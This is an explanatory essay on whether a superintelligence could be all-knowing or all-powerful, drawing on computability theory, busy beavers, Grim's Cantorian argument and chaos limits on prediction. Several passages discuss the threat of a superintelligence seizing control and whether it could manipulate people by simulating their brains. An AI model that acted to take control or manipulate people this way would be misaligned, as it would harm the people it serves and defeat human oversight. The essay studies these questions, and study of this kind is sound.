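# Arguments that no single intelligence can be all-knowing and all-powerful

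## The claim and the terms it uses

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that there would be "no omnipotent superintelligence or wonder algorithm", only "better and better gadgets". His essay concerned GPT-3, a program that continues text, and the question whether larger programs of the same kind would lead to general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the essay on his blog, with a reply of his own and Pinker's answer to it, as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. In the same sentence Pinker also ruled out an "existential threat" from such machines, so he was joining a claim about what programs can do to a claim about what people should fear. Step by step, the argument runs:

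1. The machine that people fear would have to be all-knowing or all-powerful.
2. No algorithm can be all-knowing, and none can be all-powerful.
3. So the fear is misplaced.

Pinker did not number his premises, but he has said things that support both. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he traces the fear to a picture of intelligence as a "miraculous elixir", which leads people to imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence". This is roughly premise 1. For premise 2, he argues, among other things, that what counts as intelligent depends on the goal and the environment, and that no physical system can foresee everything.

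The fear at issue is that a machine far more capable than people could take control from them or destroy them. Pinker accepts other dangers, and in his answer to Aaronson he lists mass unemployment from systems that replace workers, unfair sorting of people by systems that use their data, and deception by systems designed to fool them. He expects a different mix of policies and patches to deal with each, as with fires and drownings.

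If both premises are true, the feared machine could not exist, and the conclusion follows. But some words in the premises have several senses, and an argument may prove premise 2 in one sense when the conclusion depends on another.

### What counts as a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is one of the best-known writers on the danger, and his definition of superintelligence is a fair test of premise 1. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from dealing with other people to being wise and doing original science. He left open whether it would be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not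 intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

This definition compares the machine only with people, not with an absolute standard. A machine could meet it and still be ignorant of most truths, as long as it was well ahead of the best humans. The word "practically" also allows for exceptions, so a machine could be superintelligent even though it could not beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, where good play on both sides ends in a draw. Bostrom did not have an unlimited machine in mind, since he wrote in the same paper that computing power cannot grow exponentially forever and that a given volume and amount of energy can hold only so much information.

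Bostrom's later book defines superintelligence similarly, as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general cognitive domains (quoted in Wilks 2019). Wilks adds that Bostrom conceded this definition was vague. According to Wilks, it has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. A common short version is that a superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest.

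Premise 1 therefore does not follow from what the word means. Its defenders would have to show either that a machine that merely outclasses people would not be dangerous, or that the frightening scenarios implicitly depend on powers the definition does not include.

In his reply to Pinker, Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, only a thousand times faster. He thought that this program, together with sped-up copies of other scientists and artists, would soon be the predominant intellectual force on earth, even with limited means of acting on the physical world. Pinker objected that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas, that he was weak on quantum physics and impractical on world government, and that speed would not have helped. This is a good objection to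 calling the program superintelligent in practically every field. It is a weaker defense of premise 1, because a fast but fallible Einstein might worry people without being all-knowing.

### Algorithms and the universal machine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry defines an algorithm as a sequence of instructions that completes a task when some machine carries them out, such as the school method for adding two long numbers. In the strict sense, an algorithm must also finish, a point the physicist David Deutsch raised with Pinker in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Someone trying to solve a problem in physics may come back a year later with a solution, with nothing, or with the conclusion that the problem is insoluble. Deutsch concluded that a thinking person is running a program but not, strictly, an algorithm. Pinker agreed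 and said he had meant any mechanism or computer program. Premise 2 needs this wider reading because otherwise it would not cover programs that run indefinitely.

A task is computable if some program carries it out and finishes. Testing whether a number is prime is computable because a program can divide it by every smaller number above 1 and check whether any of them goes in evenly. A program can never finish writing out the decimal expansion of π, but the expansion still counts as computable because the program reaches any given digit after a finite number of steps.

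Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this idea exact by modelling a person who calculates on paper. His machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape marked off in squares. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square together fix what it does next, which can only be to write or erase a symbol, to move one square left or right, and to change state. The first machine in the paper prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end, on alternate squares, and it needs four states:

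- print 0 and move right;
- move right;
- print 1 and move right;
- move right and go back to the first state.

A table of rules like this one is itself a string of symbols, so another machine can read it. Turing devised a code that turns any such table into a whole number, which has 47 digits for the machine above. He then designed the universal machine, "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". Its tape starts with the coded rules of some other machine. At each step it looks up what those rules require, and so it prints whatever the other machine would have printed. It is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory.

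That last condition is generous, since Turing's tape has no end and his machines can run for any length of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions might need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe, so a proof that some Turing machine can do a task may have no practical use. But the same condition makes negative results stronger. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that Turing machines can solve every computable problem. If they are right, a proof that no Turing machine can do a task applies to every computer that anyone could build, however large.

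### Three meanings of "universal algorithm"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "universal". One meaning of "universal algorithm", used in the lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), is a program that can run every other program. Such a program exists, and Pinker does not dispute this. His *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) cites Turing's thesis as a vindication of the idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation. In the dialogue with Walker, he grants that a universal machine could in theory converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby.

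Deutsch replied that the machine lacks the knowledge. It can run a program for speaking Portuguese, but somebody has to write that program or produce it some other way. The chip in his washing machine is a universal computer too. Deutsch still concludes that some program for general intelligence must exist, because a universal computer can perform any computation that a physical object can. He may be right, but his argument doesn't establish how to find the program or how capable it must be.

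People also use the phrase for a universal learner, a method that would come to predict well in every environment of a stated, very broad class. In the simplest case, described in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), a predictor sees a growing sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each new digit, gives a probability that it will be 1. The predictor is universal if its probabilities converge on the right answers for every sequence that a program could generate. This already restricts it to computable patterns. Advocates of an approach that Ray Solomonoff began in 1964 believe that it provides such a learner and may even solve the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies learning from experience. Sterkenburg thinks the attempt fails because no computable method can be universal in this sense.

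Lastly, a universal algorithm might be a method that is best on every problem. The no-free-lunch theorems count against this possibility because they show that all search or learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem of a given kind. People disagree about how relevant that average is to real-world problems.

Pinker's "wonder algorithm" is probably closest to the method that is best at everything, since in the dialogue he doubts that one system should do every job when specialized ones are more efficient. If he is right, universal computers still exist, and there could still be a learner that is good at a great many things but the best at few of them.

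### Priors and short programs

The dispute over universal learners is largely about priors, the weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees data. Suppose you give a 1% weight to the hypothesis that a coin has two heads and 99% to the hypothesis that it is fair. After ten heads in a row, the probability that the coin has two heads rises to about 91%. If you had given the two-headed hypothesis a weight of one in a million, the same ten flips would raise its probability to only about 0.1%.

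So two learners can reason without error from the same data and reach very different conclusions. Bayesians treat learning as the updating of such weights, and on what Sterkenburg describes as the establishment view among them, logic does not determine which weights to start with. Any prior is an assumption that suits some circumstances and fails in others, and in that sense no prior is universal.

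One old suggestion is to give every hypothesis the same weight when there is no reason to prefer any. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a work sympathetic to Solomonoff, links this to the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who held that if two theories explain something equally well, it is unscientific to choose between them. It also raises the objection that believing equally in every hypothesis that fits seems unsatisfactory. In addition, the weights cannot add up to more than 1, so infinitely many hypotheses cannot all get the same positive weight. Solomonoff proposed giving more weight to shorter programs.

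An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines it for strings of 0s and 1s, as the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million alternating digits have a very short program, "print 01 half a million times", and the number of repetitions takes up about 19 bits of it. A million coin flips almost surely have no program much shorter than the flips themselves. This can be proved by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits but fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can have a program that saves more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 100 bits on a million flips is therefore below one in 10³⁰.

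The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as you like. Switching programming languages changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant, whatever the string's length, because a compiler of fixed length can translate programs from one language into the other. That constant matters little for long strings, but it can far exceed the complexity of a short one.

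Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Every string has a definite complexity, but no program can work it out for all strings. Running all the short programs to find the shortest one that prints a given string doesn't work in general, because some programs never stop and there is no general method for identifying which ones. A compression program such as gzip gives an upper estimate, but usually doesn't show how far off it is.

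### Strengths of omnipotence, kinds of omniscience

The strongest form of omnipotence is the power to bring about any outcome, including contradictory ones such as a married bachelor. A weaker form is the power to bring about any logically possible outcome, which would still include sending a signal faster than light. A still weaker form is the power to bring about anything the laws of physics allow.

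Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, distinguishes a god from a machine in roughly this way. His title shows that some people who worry about these machines do call them godlike, so the critics did not entirely invent premise 1. But for the machine he replaces "all-powerful" and "all-knowing" with "as powerful as possible" and as intelligent as possible within physical limits. (His draft is mainly about whether such a machine could also be perfectly good.) He compares these limits to those on heat engines, which can get very efficient but never reach 100%. The comparison makes premise 2 less comforting, because knowing that a machine must fall short of perfection does not tell you by how much.

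Omniscience means knowing every truth, or being able to answer every question correctly. Some questions are about mathematics, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Others are about the future, such as the weather in Paris a year from today, or about the world now, such as whether an untested drug would cure a disease. Pinker was thinking of the world and its future when he told Deutsch that knowledge cannot be deduced in the manner of Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that works everything out from the position and velocity of every particle. He added that clinical trials take time, which is a sensible point about drugs but doesn't apply to theorems, since they need no trials. Mathematics therefore gives premise 2 its cleanest test, because a machine's failure to answer a mathematical question can't be explained by missing data or slow experiments.

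## Mathematical truths that no algorithm can settle

The halting theorem shows that no program can always tell whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever finish. The answer is obvious for many programs, but not for one that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. That program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) lists the conjecture, which dates from 1742, among the oldest open problems in mathematics. A program that could always tell which programs finish would settle it, along with a great many other problems.

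### The halting theorem

Turing's 1936 paper contains the main idea, though he wrote about machines that print digits forever. The version in today's textbooks starts from the assumption that somebody has written a program H that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program halts.

1. H takes the text of a program P and an input, and answers "halts" or "runs forever".
2. A program is a piece of text, so P can take its own text as input, and H must give the right answer in that case too.
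3. Now use H to build another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D runs H to find out whether P halts on its own text. If the answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops at once.
4. Give D its own text. If H's answer about this case is "halts", D loops forever. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way.

The proof works for any H, so no program decides halting in every case. It is a diagonal argument, which takes any proposed complete method and builds a case where that method fails. The name comes from a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. Each diagonal entry records what a program does when given its own text, and D does the opposite. Variants of this construction produce cases where predictors and learners fail. *Mechanizing Undecidable Properties of Rewriting Systems using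 the Rocq Prover*, a 2026 course lecture by Dudenhefner, shows how to write the halting theorem so that a computer can check the proof.

The theorem shows that no single method works for all cases, but it doesn't identify any case that is beyond every method. H gets D wrong, but if you have H, you can run it on D, see which answer it gives, and conclude the opposite. You could even add this correction to H, and somebody would then have to build a new D that the improved version gets wrong. In fact, for any single program and input, some program gives the right answer, because one program always prints "halts", another always prints "runs forever", and one of them must be correct, though it can be hard to know which.

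### From halting to proof

Mathematicians prove theorems by deducing them from axioms. The standard axioms are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with the axiom of choice added, and nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from them. A computer can list every proof from a given set of axioms by going through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and keeping those that are valid proofs.

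Suppose a set of axioms proves only truths about programs and is strong enough to follow a computation step by step. If the axioms proved, for every program, either that it halts or that it runs forever, you could decide whether any program halts by listing proofs until you found one that settled the question. The halting theorem rules this out, so there must be some program for which the axioms prove neither. That program runs forever, because if it halted, the axioms could prove it from a record of the program's steps. So "this program never halts" is a truth that the axioms cannot prove.

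This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Kirst and Hermes (2021) gave computer-checkable proofs that, for a range of axiom systems, completeness would make halting decidable. Gödel's own 1931 proof instead builds a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove it. His second theorem adds that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. You can add the missing truth as a new axiom, but there will be another truth that the enlarged set cannot prove.

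Rice's theorem extends the halting result to almost everything a program does. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, such as ever printing the number 7, no program can correctly tell which is which in every case. To see why, take any program P and write a new one that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when P halts, so a perfect checker for printing 7 would also decide halting. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, call the theorem an ideal tool for proving what nobody can deduce about AI systems. It applies both to people inspecting a superintelligence and to a superintelligence inspecting other programs. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from writing a particular program and proving how it behaves.

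Gregory Chaitin's version concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Given axioms that prove no falsehoods, a program can list their proofs until it finds one showing that some particular string has a complexity above 11,000 bits, then print that string and stop. If the axioms, the instructions for checking proofs and the number 11,000 together take up about 10,000 bits, the whole program is shorter than 11,000 bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program that short can produce, which is a contradiction. So the axioms can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above 11,000 bits.

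But nearly every long string is that complex, so you can be almost certain that the result of a million coin flips is too, even though the axioms will never prove it. A person or machine may therefore have good reason to believe an unprovable truth.

### Busy beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a game to give a simple example of something uncomputable. It involves the Turing machines that have n states, use two symbols, and eventually halt when started on a blank tape. S(n) is the largest number of steps any of them takes. If a program could compute S(n) for every n, you could decide whether any two-symbol machine halts on a blank tape by running it for more than S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. No program can decide this for every machine, so no program can compute S(n) for every n.

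Each value is still a definite number, and by 1983 mathematicians had proved that the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Showing that this was the record required a proof that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Allen Brady, who had published the proof of the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

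An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. Blanchard and colleagues report that there are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but an efficient enumeration left 181,385,789 to examine. The collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each able to settle large families of machines in a reasonable time. The deciders could not settle 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The collaborators, most of whom had no academic affiliation, checked the whole proof in Coq, software that verifies each logical step. By July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), volunteers had also translated the proof into Lean, another proof checker, partly with the help of the AI system Claude.

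No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but people have settled the question for every two-symbol Turing machine with five states, started on a blank tape. The halting theorem rules out a general method without showing that any particular case is unsolvable. Critics who cite it against superintelligence tend to overlook this distinction.

The six-state case is much harder. The current record holder runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before halting. That number is a tower of twos, each the exponent of the one below, and the tower's height is the value of another such tower with 65,536 twos. Some six-state machines also appear to encode hard problems in number theory, and nobody knows whether they halt.

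AI systems now work on these machines too. BusyBeaverWiki's draft newsletter for September 2026, *TMBR*, attributes a rise in solved six-state machines largely to AI solvers. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini that looks for rules governing a machine's behavior and proves them in Lean. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), the system proved rules for 11 six-state machines that nobody had documented, but whether those machines halt is still unknown. This is real but limited progress, because a compact description of a machine's behavior doesn't necessarily show whether it halts.

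Beyond some point in this sequence, the standard axioms cannot settle the values. A programmer can build a Turing machine that lists every proof in ZF and halts only if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove this. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built such a machine with 7,910 states, and by August 2025 others had reduced the number to 432. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* then lists four further improvements within eleven days in October 2026, several of them made or formalized with AI help. The smallest machine, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, is dated 21 October and has 215 states. The wiki is a community page, but it links to a file for checking the result in Rocq (formerly Coq). Adding the axiom of choice does not change the number.

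If ZF is consistent and proves no falsehoods about halting, it can't prove the value of S(215) or of S(n) for any larger n. It can prove the value of S(5). Aaronson has conjectured that ZF can't prove even the value of S(20), a question he raised in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*. After the discovery of how large S(6) is, he wrote in reply to a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to lower that estimate.

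The limit also depends on the axioms. Stronger axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist, imply that ZF is consistent and hence that the 215-state machine never halts. Mathematicians who trust those axioms can accept that conclusion, and many others believe it because ZF has produced no known contradiction in about a century of use. The stronger axioms have limits too, and BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for which one such system cannot settle whether it halts.

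### Grim's argument against a set of all truths

These theorems limit programs and sets of axioms. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), the philosopher Patrick Grim argued more broadly that no being of any kind could know every truth. He based the argument on Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three things, for example, has eight subsets, counting the empty one and the whole set. Cantor's proof for infinite sets is another diagonal argument. If each member is paired with a subset, the members that do not belong to their own paired subsets form a subset themselves. No member can be paired with this subset, because that member would belong to the subset exactly when it did not.

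Grim's argument runs:

1. Suppose there is a set T of all truths.
2. To each subset of T there corresponds a truth about it, for example that some chosen truth does or does not belong to it.
3. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
5. So there are more truths than T contains, and T was not the set of all truths after all.
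6. What an omniscient being knew would make up a set of all truths, so there can be no omniscient being.

Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher who believes that God is omniscient, debated this with Grim in letters published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim 1993). Plantinga accepted that there is no set of all truths, but he rejected step 6. An omniscient being knows every true proposition and believes no false one, and he saw no reason why "every" should require a set. Grim replied that the usual account of "every" in formal logic relies on sets. He also restated the argument without sets, using properties and the relations between things.

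Plantinga then questioned the diagonal step of the restated argument, which requires a property that belongs to exactly those truths that lack the property they are paired with. He doubted that such a property always exists, since a similar construction produces the property of not applying to itself, which leads to a well-known paradox. When plausible premises together lead to a contradiction, he said, you should give up the least obvious one, and he found this premise much less obvious than the claim that every proposition is either true or not true. Grim thought this was ad hoc because Plantinga had no general rule for deciding which diagonal properties to reject. He added that if the construction produces only a "condition" and not a property, there will still be a truth about each condition, so the argument can be restarted using conditions.

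Plantinga's most interesting reply was that the argument defeats itself. Its general conclusion, that no proposition is about all propositions, is itself about all propositions. Any argument for that conclusion would also need a premise about all propositions, so if the argument were sound, one of its premises would not exist. Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and narrowed his position. He would not assert the general conclusion, but said that whenever someone proposed a particular omniscient being, he could show that it had missed something. Plantinga answered that even these particular arguments have premises about all propositions.

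Plantinga and Grim did not reach agreement. Lembke (2012) thinks Plantinga won decisively. Catterson's *Truth without truths* (2023) also rejects Grim's argument, but on the different ground that "truth" does not pick out a proper kind of thing. Plantinga's self-reference objection seems to prevent Grim from stating his result as a theorem about all beings, though it leaves a puzzle about what "all truths" could mean.

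The argument about superintelligence depends little on who is right. The halting theorem already shows that no program can answer every mathematical question, and a computer with finite memory could not store infinitely many truths even if those truths formed a set. The truths that Grim's construction adds are also rather odd, because they are about collections of other truths. A machine could miss all of them and still be better than people at physics or persuasion.

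### Whether people escape these limits

If these limits apply to people too, they give us no advantage over a machine. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that they do not apply to us, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in books of 1989 and 1994. Suppose some consistent formal system F captures everything a mathematician could ever prove about arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that F cannot prove but is true if F is consistent. Lucas and Penrose say the mathematician can see that G is true, and so can do something F cannot. Since the same reasoning works for any such F, they conclude that no program can match a human mathematician.

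The standard reply is that the mathematician has not seen that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can normally prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Claiming to know this may be reasonable for a simple system, but a system that captured a whole human mind would be vast, and nobody has read its rules. People also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system whose axioms were inconsistent, and he found out only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

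The reply looks right, though the dispute continues. Even Spivack's *Turing-Computability Excludes Phenomenal Consciousness*, which uses the halting problem to argue that computation cannot produce consciousness, calls Penrose's argument informal and says that people have contested it for 35 years without resolving it. If Penrose were right, people would have an edge over any given machine on sentences like G, but showing that this edge matters for anything else would take a further argument.

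### Provable mathematics that nobody had proved

The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, an editorial of November 2026, suggested that Gödel's theorems might limit superintelligence. If they do, machines may still have a lot of mathematics to do before they reach that limit. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased AI model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI said most of the results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each.

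International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claimed results a proof of the unique games conjecture, which is a major problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to the free group factor problem, which has been open since the 1940s. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the batch included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse the solutions.

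Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected two others, and that it revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven interesting, and only one was formally verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a colleague who, as a journal editor, would have thrown one of the papers straight into the bin.

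Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. That is a little over 150 results if each family has one main result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean check.

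Even a computer-checked proof in Lean needs a person to confirm that its formal statement matches the claim. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof alongside the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result.

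We can't determine from the manuscripts what fraction of open problems the model can solve, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the failures too, which the company says number in the thousands. Some of those problems might be unprovable from the standard axioms, while others might just need a better idea or more computing time, and a failed attempt doesn't show which. The successes are more informative, because each correct proof almost certainly uses only axioms that mathematicians have accepted for decades, so incompleteness was not the obstacle to solving those problems.

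## Chaos, missing data and the need for experiments

Unlike proving a theorem, predicting the weather in Paris two weeks from now requires measurements of today's air, and those always contain some error. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so two starting points that no instrument can tell apart soon lead to very different outcomes. Chaos bears more directly on superintelligence than Gödel's theorems do, because a machine that acts in the world has to predict the results of its actions.

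### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose a forecast starts with an error e₀, and the error doubles every T days. After t days it has grown to e₀ × 2^(t/T). The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, for example the typical difference between two randomly chosen July days. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the forecast horizon:

t = T × log₂(E/e₀)

Better measurements make e₀ smaller, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds 2 × log₂(1000), or about 20 days. Each additional 20 days requires another factor of a thousand, so extending the horizon by 60 days requires measurements a billion times as precise as today's.

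A conference paper, *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), shows the effect with a simple rule: take a number, square it, subtract 1.9, and repeat once a second. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by the width of an atom, predictions stay accurate for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends this to 74 seconds. Even measuring down to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, only roughly triples the original 49 seconds.

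The physical example that people cite most in this debate is pinball. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a frictionless table with three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Two balls approach a bumper on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart.
2. They hit the curved surface at slightly different places, where it faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R.
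3. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
4. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next bumper, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart, which is 5d.

So the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it is 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so one ball may hit the next bumper in the middle while the other misses it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, since fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three. A machine could be more precise, but a millionfold gain in precision adds only about nine bounces.

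The formula for the horizon assumes that tiny errors double no faster than large ones. In the atmosphere they may grow much faster. An error in a small eddy spreads to eddies twice the size, and so on up, and each step takes less time when the eddies are smaller. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* describes a 1969 argument of this kind by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, in which halving the size of the eddies multiplies the time each step takes by about 0.63. If the final step, up to the largest eddies, takes one day, the steps before it take 0.63 days, 0.40 days, 0.25 days and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 2.7 days. Measuring ever smaller eddies would then never extend the forecast beyond a fixed limit, and the 20 extra days in the example above might be unobtainable at any precision.

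### What chaos implies about superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to question the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability in nearly every domain. They consider a superintelligence with as much thinking power and memory as you like, constrained only by the laws of physics. Even this superintelligence may have little room to beat people at a task, they say, either because the task is so easy that people are already nearly perfect at it, or because it is so hard that nobody can be good at it. They put long-range prediction of chaotic systems in the second group. Their main example is the weather. They say that beyond about 10 days, large simulations predict it less accurately than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

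This is also their answer to the idea of Laplace's demon, the imagined intellect that works everything out from the position and velocity of every particle. Even if someone with exact knowledge of the present could predict the future exactly, approximate knowledge wouldn't be enough to predict it even roughly. They accept that a lot remains predictable, since the statistics of a chaotic system are often stable even when its path is not. For example, nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but weather records show how often it rains there in July. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also shift unpredictably.

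Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. A superintelligence therefore couldn't manipulate you by running a copy of your brain and trying out sentences on it until one worked. This seems right, but a superintelligence might not need a copy, since con artists manipulate people without one.

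Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied that Heninger and Johnson had merged two separate claims. He agrees that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but he thinks it could still be far more capable than humans. He expects that an AI could eventually do what 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people would do if they thought at 100 times human speed, worked together and controlled trillions of robot bodies. It could not forecast the weather a year ahead or predict a particular person's exact thoughts next Tuesday, but it would far surpass any human organization.

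Heninger and Johnson had also suggested that chaos in the brain might make human-level AI harder to build. Byrnes was skeptical of this too. He argues that there must be some reason brains can reliably do improbable things, such as getting people to the moon and keeping them alive in Antarctica, and that a programmer could write code that works on the same principles. If some of those principles require unpredictability, he says, the code can use a random number generator.

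The chaos argument supports the premise that no machine can be all-knowing, but does little to support the premise that only an all-knowing machine would be frightening. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* raises a further objection: if chaos prevented effective planning, it would prevent people from planning too, yet people plan quite well in a world full of chaotic systems. Showing that a machine couldn't do much better would require showing that humanity has already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which nobody has done.

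People can also cope with chaos without predicting it. Rapidly vibrating the pivot can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright. Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that bring it back, so it seldom goes near the bumpers. He takes this as evidence of a ceiling on skill, because even the experts avoid the chaotic part of the table. But it also shows that somebody can be very good at pinball without being able to predict 12 bounces.

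How much this matters probably varies by task. AI Impacts compares tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, with chess, where machines have been better than the best human since 1997, and with pinball among the bumpers, where nobody can plan far ahead. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that long-term goals are more like pinball, so people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work has longer horizons. AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect but doubts that it is close to zero, because humans are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

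### Testing the weather limit

Machine learning has changed weather forecasting since the two-week limit became conventional wisdom, so it offers a check on how firm such limits are. The new models learn from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. On many common measures they beat the best simulations based on physics, but there is still a limit to how far ahead they can forecast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trained one that stays useful for 9.1 days (*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026), by the usual standard of a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal. This is close to the 10 days that Heninger and Johnson gave.

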